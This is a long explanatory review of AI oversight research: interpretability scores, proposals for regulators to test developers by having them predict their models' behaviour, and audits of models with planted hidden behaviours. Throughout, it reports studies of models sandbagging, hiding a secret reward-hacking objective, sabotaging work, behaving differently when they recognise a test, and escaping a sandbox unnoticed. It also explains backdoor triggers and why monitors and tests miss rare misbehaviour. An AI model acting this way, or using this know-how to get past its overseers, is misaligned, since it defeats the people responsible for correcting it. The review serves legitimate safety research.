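A description can be accurate for one collection of texts and wrong for another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection they tried:

| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
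|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Asking what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Starting with a date and reporting an event |
| Novels | Someone taking out an object, such as a walkie-talkie |

A researcher who had only the Quora questions might describe this as a neuron for song titles. More Quora questions would probably confirm the description, because they would be the same sort of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections.

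They attribute the illusion partly to the collections, each of which covers a narrow range of English. BERT also represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly tend to resemble each other whatever the neuron does. Random combinations of neurons showed patterns 82 per cent of the time and single neurons 80 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for sentences picked at random. Finding a pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights.

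Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing descriptions on several datasets. This matters for oversight because a model may misbehave only on inputs unlike those used to write the descriptions.

### Cheaper and stricter scores

Partly because of these problems, many researchers turned from neurons to learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A single autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to score with the original method.

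Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) therefore used simpler tasks in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, a model reads a description and says which of several passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model says which passages have the marks on the words that activate the feature. Scoring 100,000 features with an open Llama model costs about $600 to $700 by either method, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. Fuzzing scores also agreed best with human ratings of the descriptions (a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

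These scores measure only when a feature is active, so Paulo and colleagues added a test of its effects. They strengthened a feature while the model was writing and checked whether the resulting text made the description more likely. Features that did well on fuzzing tended to do slightly worse on this test. One feature makes the model write words related to reputation, but no simple description covers the texts that activate it. Under a prediction test alone, it would have counted as poorly understood.

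Scoring rules can also favour descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

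Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. Of the three measures, only overlap puts "pet" alone in first place. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making correct descriptions narrower or broader and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including overlap and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when they calculated it on the usual mixture of top and random passages, so the main flaw in the 2023 scores was the choice of texts, not the formula.

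Researchers still use simulation scoring in 2026. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses it as one of four scores for learned features, and finds that pipeline setup choices are the main source of variation in scores. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a coarser version, in which a model reads 50 documents and predicts each one's activation band.

### The return to single neurons

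In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In the 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the new one comes from preliminary audits that count a neuron's jobs rather than scoring predictions. Cammarata also says the new estimate depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

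A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), does use prediction tests. AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom contains near misses, such as "Thursday" for the neuron that fires on "Wednesday".

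Tigges and colleagues' simulation test is more convincing because it includes an intervention. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Using activations simulated from the descriptions in place of the real ones reversed 73 per cent of the damage that could be reversed. The descriptions therefore captured much of the firing pattern that the model's predictions depend on, at least where the neurons fire strongly.

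inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that another of the study's findings, that a model needs only its most active neurons at any moment, comes from a single model. In tests of 23 models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. An overseer of a large model would then have more descriptions to check for each word.

In Anthropic's paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to say who wrote the last of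 the four Gospels. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John.

The case that neurons are understandable rests partly on prediction tests, but Anthropic's contribution does not use them. Anthropic's "John" neuron would look like a confused mixture to someone who studied only the texts that make it fire.

### What predicting a component adds

Predicting a component's activity tests a claim about the mechanism more directly than predicting the model's answers does. Someone who wrongly believes that count_passes checks every score can still predict many of its outputs correctly, but they will get the first value of i wrong on every list.

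Predicting activations from a description can reveal things about a model that its answers don't. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions helped uncover cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. An observer could have predicted its answers in those cases without learning this. The researchers checked their findings by other methods, because a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still get some details wrong.

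An overseer who can predict a neuron's activity still has no standard to judge it by. People have some idea of what a model's answers should be, but no specification for when a given neuron should fire. To judge whether a neuron is involved in misbehaviour, the overseer has to connect it to an answer, which requires an intervention or other evidence of the neuron's effects.

Simulation scores also measure the quality of descriptions, not the skill of overseers, because the same simulator makes all the predictions. An overseer can use the scores to decide which descriptions to rely on, but the scores don't show whether a person or model that predicts neurons' activity well would be better than others at noticing that something is wrong.

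## Testing developers by asking them to predict their models

Before letting a company release a model, a regulator would want to know whether the company understands it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed testing this by having developers predict what their model will do before anyone runs it. A developer who predicted badly could face more testing or lose permission to release the model.

Failing such a test would be a good reason for caution, but passing it would be a much weaker reason for confidence, because the most dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in the test, or the examiners may be unable to trigger it.

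### Two proposals

The stricter proposal, from June 2023, would have banned powerful models whose outputs their developers could not predict. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Under the proposal, a government would write new prompts, and the developer would have to predict these probabilities for each prompt without running the model. The developer would pass if its average error stayed below a fixed limit. It could use other AI systems, but only ones it could predict equally well.

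The proposal's author thought that nobody could make such precise predictions without learning a lot about how the model works. The rule would also give companies a commercial reason to study their models and to build more predictable ones. But it was so demanding that the author doubted anyone could pass without serious effort and further research, even for a toy model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters.

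Averaging the errors can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose the error on a prompt is the difference between the natural logarithms of the real and predicted probabilities. If a developer predicts that the model will give a dangerous word a probability of 0.5 per cent, and the model gives it 75 per cent, the error is ln(0.75 / 0.005) = 5.0. Over 200 prompts, that error adds only 0.025 to the average.

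One reader pointed out that the rule, taken literally, would let a company release a harmful model as long as it had predicted the harm. Ana was in this position with count_passes, the function that skips the first score. She predicted its wrong output perfectly but had no standard to judge it by. Another reader suggested that a developer could cheat by building a model that gives simple, predictable answers unless the prompt contains a secret password. The author first presented the test as enough to justify releasing a model, but soon reduced it to one test among several. In March 2024 the author withdrew support for the test because they no longer believed in the kind of deceptive model that had motivated it.

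Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, made a more modest proposal for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Chan calls the person or team making the predictions the actor and the person grading them the judge. The actor sees the results of some initial tests of a model and predicts the results of other tests, which Chan calls test evaluations. For a regulator examining a developer, it would work like this:

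1. The developer submits its model and its own test results.
2. The regulator writes new tests of the same kind of task, with a wider variety of inputs.
3. The developer works in a monitored room where it can't run these tests. It reads a detailed description of them and predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each.
4. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

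The new tests might, for example, ask about a different set of chemical weapons than the old ones did, or give the model a tool such as web search, because users will do so after release.

Chan wants the actor to succeed only through some insight into how the model generalises, or how its behaviour in one set of situations carries over to others. The regulator could therefore describe the new tests only in outline or hold back some of the initial results. It could also limit the actor's time, computing power or access to the model. But if the limits are too tight, even someone who understands the model well will fail.

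A developer that scored close to 50 per cent on yes/no questions would have shown little understanding. The regulator might then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release. Chan reasons that someone who can't predict a few extra tests probably can't predict the model's behaviour in the real world either. That supports acting on a low score, but it doesn't imply that a developer with a high score can predict the model's real-world behaviour.

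Chan is unsure that the exercise is worth the trouble. A developer that doubts its tests could run more of them instead. Everyone may also predict about equally badly, in which case the scores would be informative about the field but not about any particular developer.

### Hubinger's objection

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (March 2023), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had already considered prediction tests and rejected them as insufficient. He agreed that regulators should test whether developers understand their models, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever someone tested it. He also saw the appeal of prediction tests, since whether a model will one day turn against its users depends on how it generalises.

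He questioned whether skill at predicting ordinary behaviour carries over to the cases that matter. He suggested that the best way to get better at predicting a language model is probably to study text from the web and practise guessing the next word. That would improve a person's score without teaching them anything about what the model might do when it has a chance to cause harm.

When the June proposal appeared, Hubinger gave the extreme example of a superintelligent model that predicts text extremely well, but only because doing so serves a hidden goal. Developers could predict the model by learning about text, and their predictions would stay accurate until the model saw a good opportunity to stop pretending. The proposal's author replied that developers would have to pass the test with weaker models first, and that very precise predictions would require some knowledge of the model's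 internal workings. Neither had evidence about how precise the predictions would need to be. The later experiments with language models as observers lend Hubinger some support, since observers often matched a model's answers just by answering the questions themselves.

A developer could also pass by training a second, similar model and copying its answers. Hubinger pointed out that this produces no understanding of either model. Similarly, a person could paste count_passes into another file, run it, and correctly predict that the original returns 1 for [70, 40, 90] without having read the loop. The June proposal tried to prevent developers from copying a second model's answers by restricting helper systems. Chan's limit on computing power would help less if the developer had trained the second model before the examination.

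### A trigger that nobody can test

Hubinger also argued that some important cases can't be tested at all, and cited an example devised by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. It uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has publicly identified. Anyone can check that 53 × 61 = 3,233, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes some searching, and the search becomes infeasible with known methods when the number is long enough.

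Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. An overseer might know exactly how this model works and still be unable to write an input that makes it misbehave. On every test that anyone can set, this overseer makes the same predictions, and so gets the same score, as someone who thinks the model is harmless. If the factors ever become public, the model will start to misbehave.

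The example is artificial, and the June proposal expresses doubt that training would produce anything like it. An overseer with access to the model's internals might also be able to remove the condition, so that the model misbehaves openly. This would be much harder if the condition were spread through the network in a form that nobody recognised. But examiners may be unable to reproduce even a trigger that doesn't involve cryptography, such as an event that hasn't happened yet or an opportunity they can't imitate convincingly.

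### The arithmetic of rare misbehaviour

Even when examiners could trigger the misbehaviour, they may not happen to do so. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 input in 10,000, and two overseers have to predict, for each input, whether it will behave well. Jonas always predicts good behaviour. Kira knows what triggers the misbehaviour and predicts every case, but she also expects misbehaviour on 3 per cent of the ordinary inputs, where there is none. Her score on random inputs is

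0.9999 × 0.97 + 0.0001 × 1 = 0.970003

| | Jonas | Kira |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs predicted correctly | 100% | 97% |
| Misbehaviours predicted | 0% | 100% |
| Score on random inputs | 99.99% | 97.00% |
| Score if half the inputs trigger misbehaviour | 50% | 98.5% |

Jonas beats Kira by three percentage points on random inputs and would never catch anything. A longer quiz is not much help. The chance that a random test of 200 inputs contains at least one misbehaviour is

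1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.0 per cent

In the other 98 per cent of tests, Jonas gets full marks and Kira gets about 194 out of 200. The test would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of including a misbehaviour, and Jonas would lose only one mark for missing it.

Chan suggests comparing the actor with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. That could make things worse here. A control group that assumed the model always behaves well would get the same score as Jonas, so the regulator would conclude that Kira, the only person who knows about the trigger, doesn't understand the model.

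Chan also considers penalising developers more heavily for underestimating a model's dangers than for overestimating them. This would penalise Jonas if the model misbehaved during the test, but usually it wouldn't. It might also encourage developers to predict danger everywhere, so Chan suggests that regulators could mark the reasoning behind each prediction too. This is promising because Kira could describe the trigger in her reasoning even if it never appeared in the test.

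Kira's approach has a drawback too, because she raises about 300 false alarms and one real one for every 10,000 inputs. If someone has to investigate each alarm, hiring her makes sense only when an undetected misbehaviour would do more damage than 300 investigations cost. Hiring her is easy to justify for a model that might help someone make a weapon, but not for one that occasionally gets a restaurant's opening hours wrong.

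The obvious remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to balance the test, as Hase and Bansal did between a model's right and wrong answers. But examiners can balance a test for misbehaviour only if they already have examples of it, and finding those is the overseer's job. They could use examples from real use or plant the misbehaviour themselves, as researchers do when they audit models with hidden behaviours. Hubinger would go further and judge understanding by the worst case instead of the average, but he did not have a way to test this.

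### Classifiers that agree on all the available data

A prediction test can also miss a common misbehaviour if none of the available inputs reveals it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, described this as the problem of discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. The overseer has two classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) that give the same answer to every available input, and has to identify the one that works as intended.

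Marks and colleagues built a small example from short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could do equally well by detecting profession or gender.

| Biography | In the training data? | Answer if it uses profession | Answer if it uses gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | Yes | Professor | Professor |
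| Female nurse | Yes | Nurse | Nurse |
| Female professor | No | Professor | Nurse |
| Male nurse | No | Nurse | Professor |

An overseer who believed that the classifier used profession and one who believed that it used gender would make the same predictions on the first two rows. More biographies like these would not distinguish the two overseers. A single biography of a female professor probably would, but in the hard version of the problem the overseer has no such biographies. In an easier version, the overseer has them but not their correct labels.

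The researchers solved the hard version for this example by looking inside the classifier, a small language model with a final layer added to give the answer. Using sparse autoencoders, they found the 67 features that most affected its answers and judged 55 of them to be about gender. Switching off those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy at identifying professions on a balanced set of biographies from 62 to 89 per cent. Retraining the final layer on the original data then raised accuracy to 93 per cent, as good as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

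The overseers relied on evidence about the mechanism and on knowing that the classifier was supposed to sort people by profession, neither of which a prediction score measures. Most people would recognise a feature for female pronouns as irrelevant to that task. Marks expects the same method to fail on a harder pair of classifiers, where one detects whether a statement is true and the other whether clever people believe it. The features for "true" and "believed by clever people" could look alike to the person inspecting them.

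The solution also implicitly relies on some prediction. The researchers interpreted each feature partly from the texts that activated it, and such interpretations can be wrong in the same ways that descriptions of neurons were. They could check their judgement only because, unlike an overseer facing the hard version, they had the balanced data and could measure the result.

### Models that recognise a test

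All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when tested as it does elsewhere, an assumption that has become harder to defend. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, summarised its recent findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of this research by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones.

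A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look safe would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

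In a small experiment, a newer Anthropic model responded more than its predecessor to being told about a test, which is the more worrying direction of change. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative. The result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the line gave models a hint about the test's purpose as well as the information that they were being tested.

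A developer who predicted that Fable 5.2 would cheat 7 per cent of the time would be right about the labelled task but badly wrong about the unlabelled one. In Chan's scheme, the initial tests and the new ones could share the features that reveal them as tests. The developer would then score well by learning to predict how the model behaves when tested, but would know little about what it does for customers.

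Companies can respond by monitoring the model in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests and audits. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网 reports results from AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, a closed environment that models were asked to break out of. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try.

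### Whether every oversight question is a prediction

These failures all involve predicting a model's ordinary outputs. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, by Transluce, a research group that builds tools for overseeing AI, argues that prediction can cover much more if it includes experiments on the model. The paper hypothesizes that any well-defined oversight question amounts to inferring some results of a computer program from other results of the same program. The program may change the model's input, alter its activations or retrain it, and then measure what happens.

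Take the question of when a model sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability. Transluce turns this into a program with these steps:

1. Generate 20 tasks that fit a description, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. Run the model on each task twice, once with a label saying that this is a safety evaluation and once without.
3. Have another model rate the skill of each answer from 0 to 10.
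4. Report whether the unlabelled answers scored more than 1.5 points higher on average.

An ordinary prediction test gives the description and asks for the result. The overseer's question goes the other way: given that there was a gap, what was the description? Bayes' rule connects the two. Write s for the kind of task and G for a gap of more than 1.5 points:

P(s | G) = P(G | s) × P(s) / P(G)

Here are some invented numbers for a model that mainly sandbags on virus research.

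| Kind of task | Share of tasks, P(s) | Chance of a gap, P(G given s) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Mathematics | 9% | 1% | 0.0009 |
| Virus research | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 |

The products add up to 0.0108, the overall probability of a gap. Someone who always predicts "no gap" is therefore right 98.9 per cent of the time, but those predictions are as useless as Jonas's. Given a gap, the probability that the task was virus research is 0.0090 / 0.0108, or 83 per cent, so a person who can infer the likely task from a gap has found the misbehaviour.

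Transluce uses the same approach for hidden objectives. The program takes a possible objective and a kind of task, then checks whether the model's answers usually advance the objective and whether the model usually denies having it when asked. The overseer has to infer which combinations of objective and task pass both checks.

The idea works well on count_passes. Suppose the program compares the function's output with the correct count and reports whether they match. The backward question is then which lists produce a mismatch, and anyone who can answer that it is every list starting with a pass has found the bug. Ana could have found it too, but only because the program now contains the correct count, which nobody had given her. The test supplies the specification that the overseer previously had to know.

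That is why the hypothesis depends so heavily on the term "well-defined". Someone has to decide that sandbagging means a gap of 1.5 points, and that another model's ratings fairly measure skill. These decisions are hardest in the cases Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind, where people can't fully write down what they want from a system. Transluce plans for its overseer to help people turn vague questions into programs, but a person would still have to recognise whether the program tests for the right thing.

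Marks's classifiers are less of a problem for the hypothesis. A program could change "he" to "she" in each biography, or switch off the features for gender, and measure how often the answer changes. The two classifiers would give different results, so an overseer who could predict those results could tell them apart. This is an advantage over a test that uses only the available biographies.

If a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, the question "Which inputs make the model misbehave?" has a definite answer, but giving an example of such an input would require factoring the number. An experiment on the model's internals might make factoring unnecessary, but only if the overseer could find the part that checks for the primes.

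The sandbagging program is also less reliable for models that recognise tests. It depends on the model treating a task as a test when it sees the label and not otherwise. If a model treats nearly every task as a test, it may underperform in both conditions, and the gap between them will be close to zero. The overseer could predict that result correctly and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't sandbag.

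So far, Transluce's evidence for the hypothesis is a set of worked examples in which it writes oversight questions as programs. It has not yet trained the overseer, but plans to do so on about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, using the actual results as the right answers. Transluce expects that the overseer would at first suggest plausible inputs but seldom find the narrow range that triggers a rare misbehaviour, so a further stage of training would reward it for successful searches.

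A regulator could ask the backward question without waiting for such a model. It could ask a developer which kinds of input are most likely to make the model break a particular rule, rather than asking for predictions of 200 ordinary answers, and then test the model on those inputs. Kira would name the trigger immediately, while Jonas would have no inputs to suggest. But if neither the developer nor the regulator found a violation, the regulator wouldn't know whether the model was safe or the search was poor.

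## Audits of models with planted hidden behaviours

Researchers can measure detection directly by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The auditors' success in these audits depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model and what they gave the auditors. But none of the audits scored the auditors on predicting the model's ordinary outputs, so they can't show whether people who predict outputs well are also good at finding hidden behaviours.

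### Why researchers plant behaviours

When researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model, they can count how often auditors find it. In an ordinary audit, they can't tell how much the auditors missed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

Suppose the same agent then finds 14 unplanned problems in a new model. If it finds 70% of unplanned problems, as it did with planted ones, the model has about 14 / 0.7 = 20 problems, and the agent has missed about six. If unplanned problems are harder to find, it has missed more.

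### The 2025 hidden-objective audit

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an audit Anthropic ran in 2025, in which four teams of people investigated a model with a secret objective. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit systematic mistakes made by reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Reward models score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters.

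Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with an open model and describe it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model first learned about 52 supposed biases in reward models from invented documents. These included a preference for answers that recommend films or use unnecessary decimal places. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting all but a few of the biases, and the open copy came to exploit those few as well.

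An auditor could therefore learn to predict the film recommendations without discovering the objective behind them. An auditor who knew the objective and had read the documents could also predict habits the model was never trained to show. In this case, finding the objective would probably improve prediction more than prediction would help in finding the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show what makes a good auditor, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the hidden behaviour.

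AI agents can repeat the audit, because each run starts afresh. Anthropic's agents solved it in 13 per cent of runs. They tended to fixate on early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to the agents' success. However, the researchers had used this audit to develop the agents, so the rates may be higher than on a new one.

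### How AuditBench works

AuditBench is a set of 56 models for testing auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most answers, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

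The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 sample chats that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, in two ways. In the milder version, the models imitated answers that did not reveal the behaviour. In the stricter version, called KTO, they also learned from confessions marked as bad answers. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

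The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool:

- Three tools changed how the agent prompted the model. It could write the first words of the model's answer (prefilling), have the model write the user's message (user sampling), or have it continue plain text outside a chat (text completion).
- Three were automated versions of these, in which another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent received all the results.
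- One gave the agent summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program.
- Five used the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles turned activations into features, likely words or plain-English descriptions. The other two steered the model by changing its activations, one towards honesty and one towards confessing.

At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on every model, or 896 times in all.

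This scoring is generous because an agent loses no marks for nine wrong guesses. Every model has a planted behaviour, so an agent that suspects every model is not penalised for false alarms either. An agent that had memorised the published list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them without investigating and succeed 71 per cent of the time.

Other audits include harmless models to test for false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and others, in which human auditors had to classify five models as deliberately underperforming or harmless. They classified only one correctly, and two of the five after they were allowed to train the models.

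### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |

The automated tools did best, but mainly on models trained on documents. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the document-trained models with the milder training against confessing. This is probably because continuing a text resembles how those models learned the behaviour. On models trained on sample chats with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

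The tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the KTO-trained models. A company that tested its tools only on the easy models would have overestimated how much the tools helped.

Tools could still greatly help the agent find particular behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs on an easy version of the model. With sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in eight, because seeing features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14.

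A newer method has since beaten all of these tools on AuditBench. *Introspection Adapters (2026)* trains models to report behaviours they have learned.

### Evidence that auditors failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using an agent, whether each tool's output contained useful evidence. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help an agent investigate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it, each similar to a way of missing a bug.

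Agents often underused their tools. They never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When they had prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have said anyway. This is similar to testing count_passes only on lists that start with a fail, for which the function always returns the right answer.

Agents also followed false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

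Agents sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis even when they had good evidence. One model wrote code that returned the expected test answers without solving the problem. Its active features included one for the format of programming competition problems, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for a tendency to please the user. The language models that reviewed code made a similar mistake when they described a program's symptoms correctly but named the wrong type of bug.

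An auditor has less to check a model's behaviour against than a programmer who knows what a function should return. There is no written specification of how enthusiastic PRISM-4 should be after ten messages, so the agent has to rely on a general idea of how assistants behave.

Evidence can also be lost between stages of an audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not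 been trained to hide the sabotage.

### How the auditor's information changes the result

The same auditor can get different results from the same model depending on what it has read beforehand. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues tested this in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), using Petri on models that had no planted behaviour. The auditor invented a coding task, played the user and tried to get the model to misbehave. Three judge models then scored the misbehaviour from 1 to 10.

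Some auditors received a real codebase for inspiration. Others received transcripts of the model taking a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract. The table gives the average scores for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Each average comes from 18 to 20 audits.

| Auditor and model audited | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
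|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 could therefore look almost faultless or very prone to cheating, depending on the auditor and the material the auditor read. For the other two kinds of misbehaviour, following harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad idea, neither kind of material had a consistent effect.

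The transcripts seem to have contributed little, since scores rose nearly as much when auditors received only the benchmark's abstract. The abstract gave auditors a better idea of what kind of cheating to look for, whereas the transcripts showed how this particular model behaves. If auditors mainly needed to know how a model behaves, the transcripts should have helped more. This is only weak evidence against that view, because the auditors may not have known how to use the transcripts, and the increase disappeared when the researchers described the same misbehaviour differently.

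The effect of the codebase is hard to interpret. It may have limited the scenarios the auditor could imagine, which would make the low scores misleading. Or the models may cheat less on realistic tasks, which would make the low scores more accurate. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave auditors real codebases, system prompts and tool definitions. The audits became much harder to distinguish from real use, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. When Slater and colleagues repeated that scenario, cheating fell in three of the four pairings by their own scoring, but not significantly by Kissane and colleagues' yes/no scoring. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how the judges score cheating.

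### Studies that come close to testing both skills

AuditBench scores only whether the agent names the hidden behaviour. The 2025 audit, the sabotage and sandbagging audits, and the study of auditors' context also report no scores for predicting ordinary outputs.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, came closest. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule used between one and four of them. An agent saw ten inputs with the model's answers, wrote down what it thought the rule was, and used this to predict the model's answers to 90 more inputs. The researchers scored the predictions and also checked whether the agent had named the right fields. The field score is

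F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the named fields that the rule uses, and recall is the share of the rule's fields that the agent named.

Some agents also received the output of RelP, a method that estimates how much each field affected the model's answer. The table gives the results for models that were not trained to explain themselves.

| Fields in the rule | Prediction accuracy, examples only | Prediction accuracy, with RelP | Field score, examples only | Field score, with RelP |
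|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
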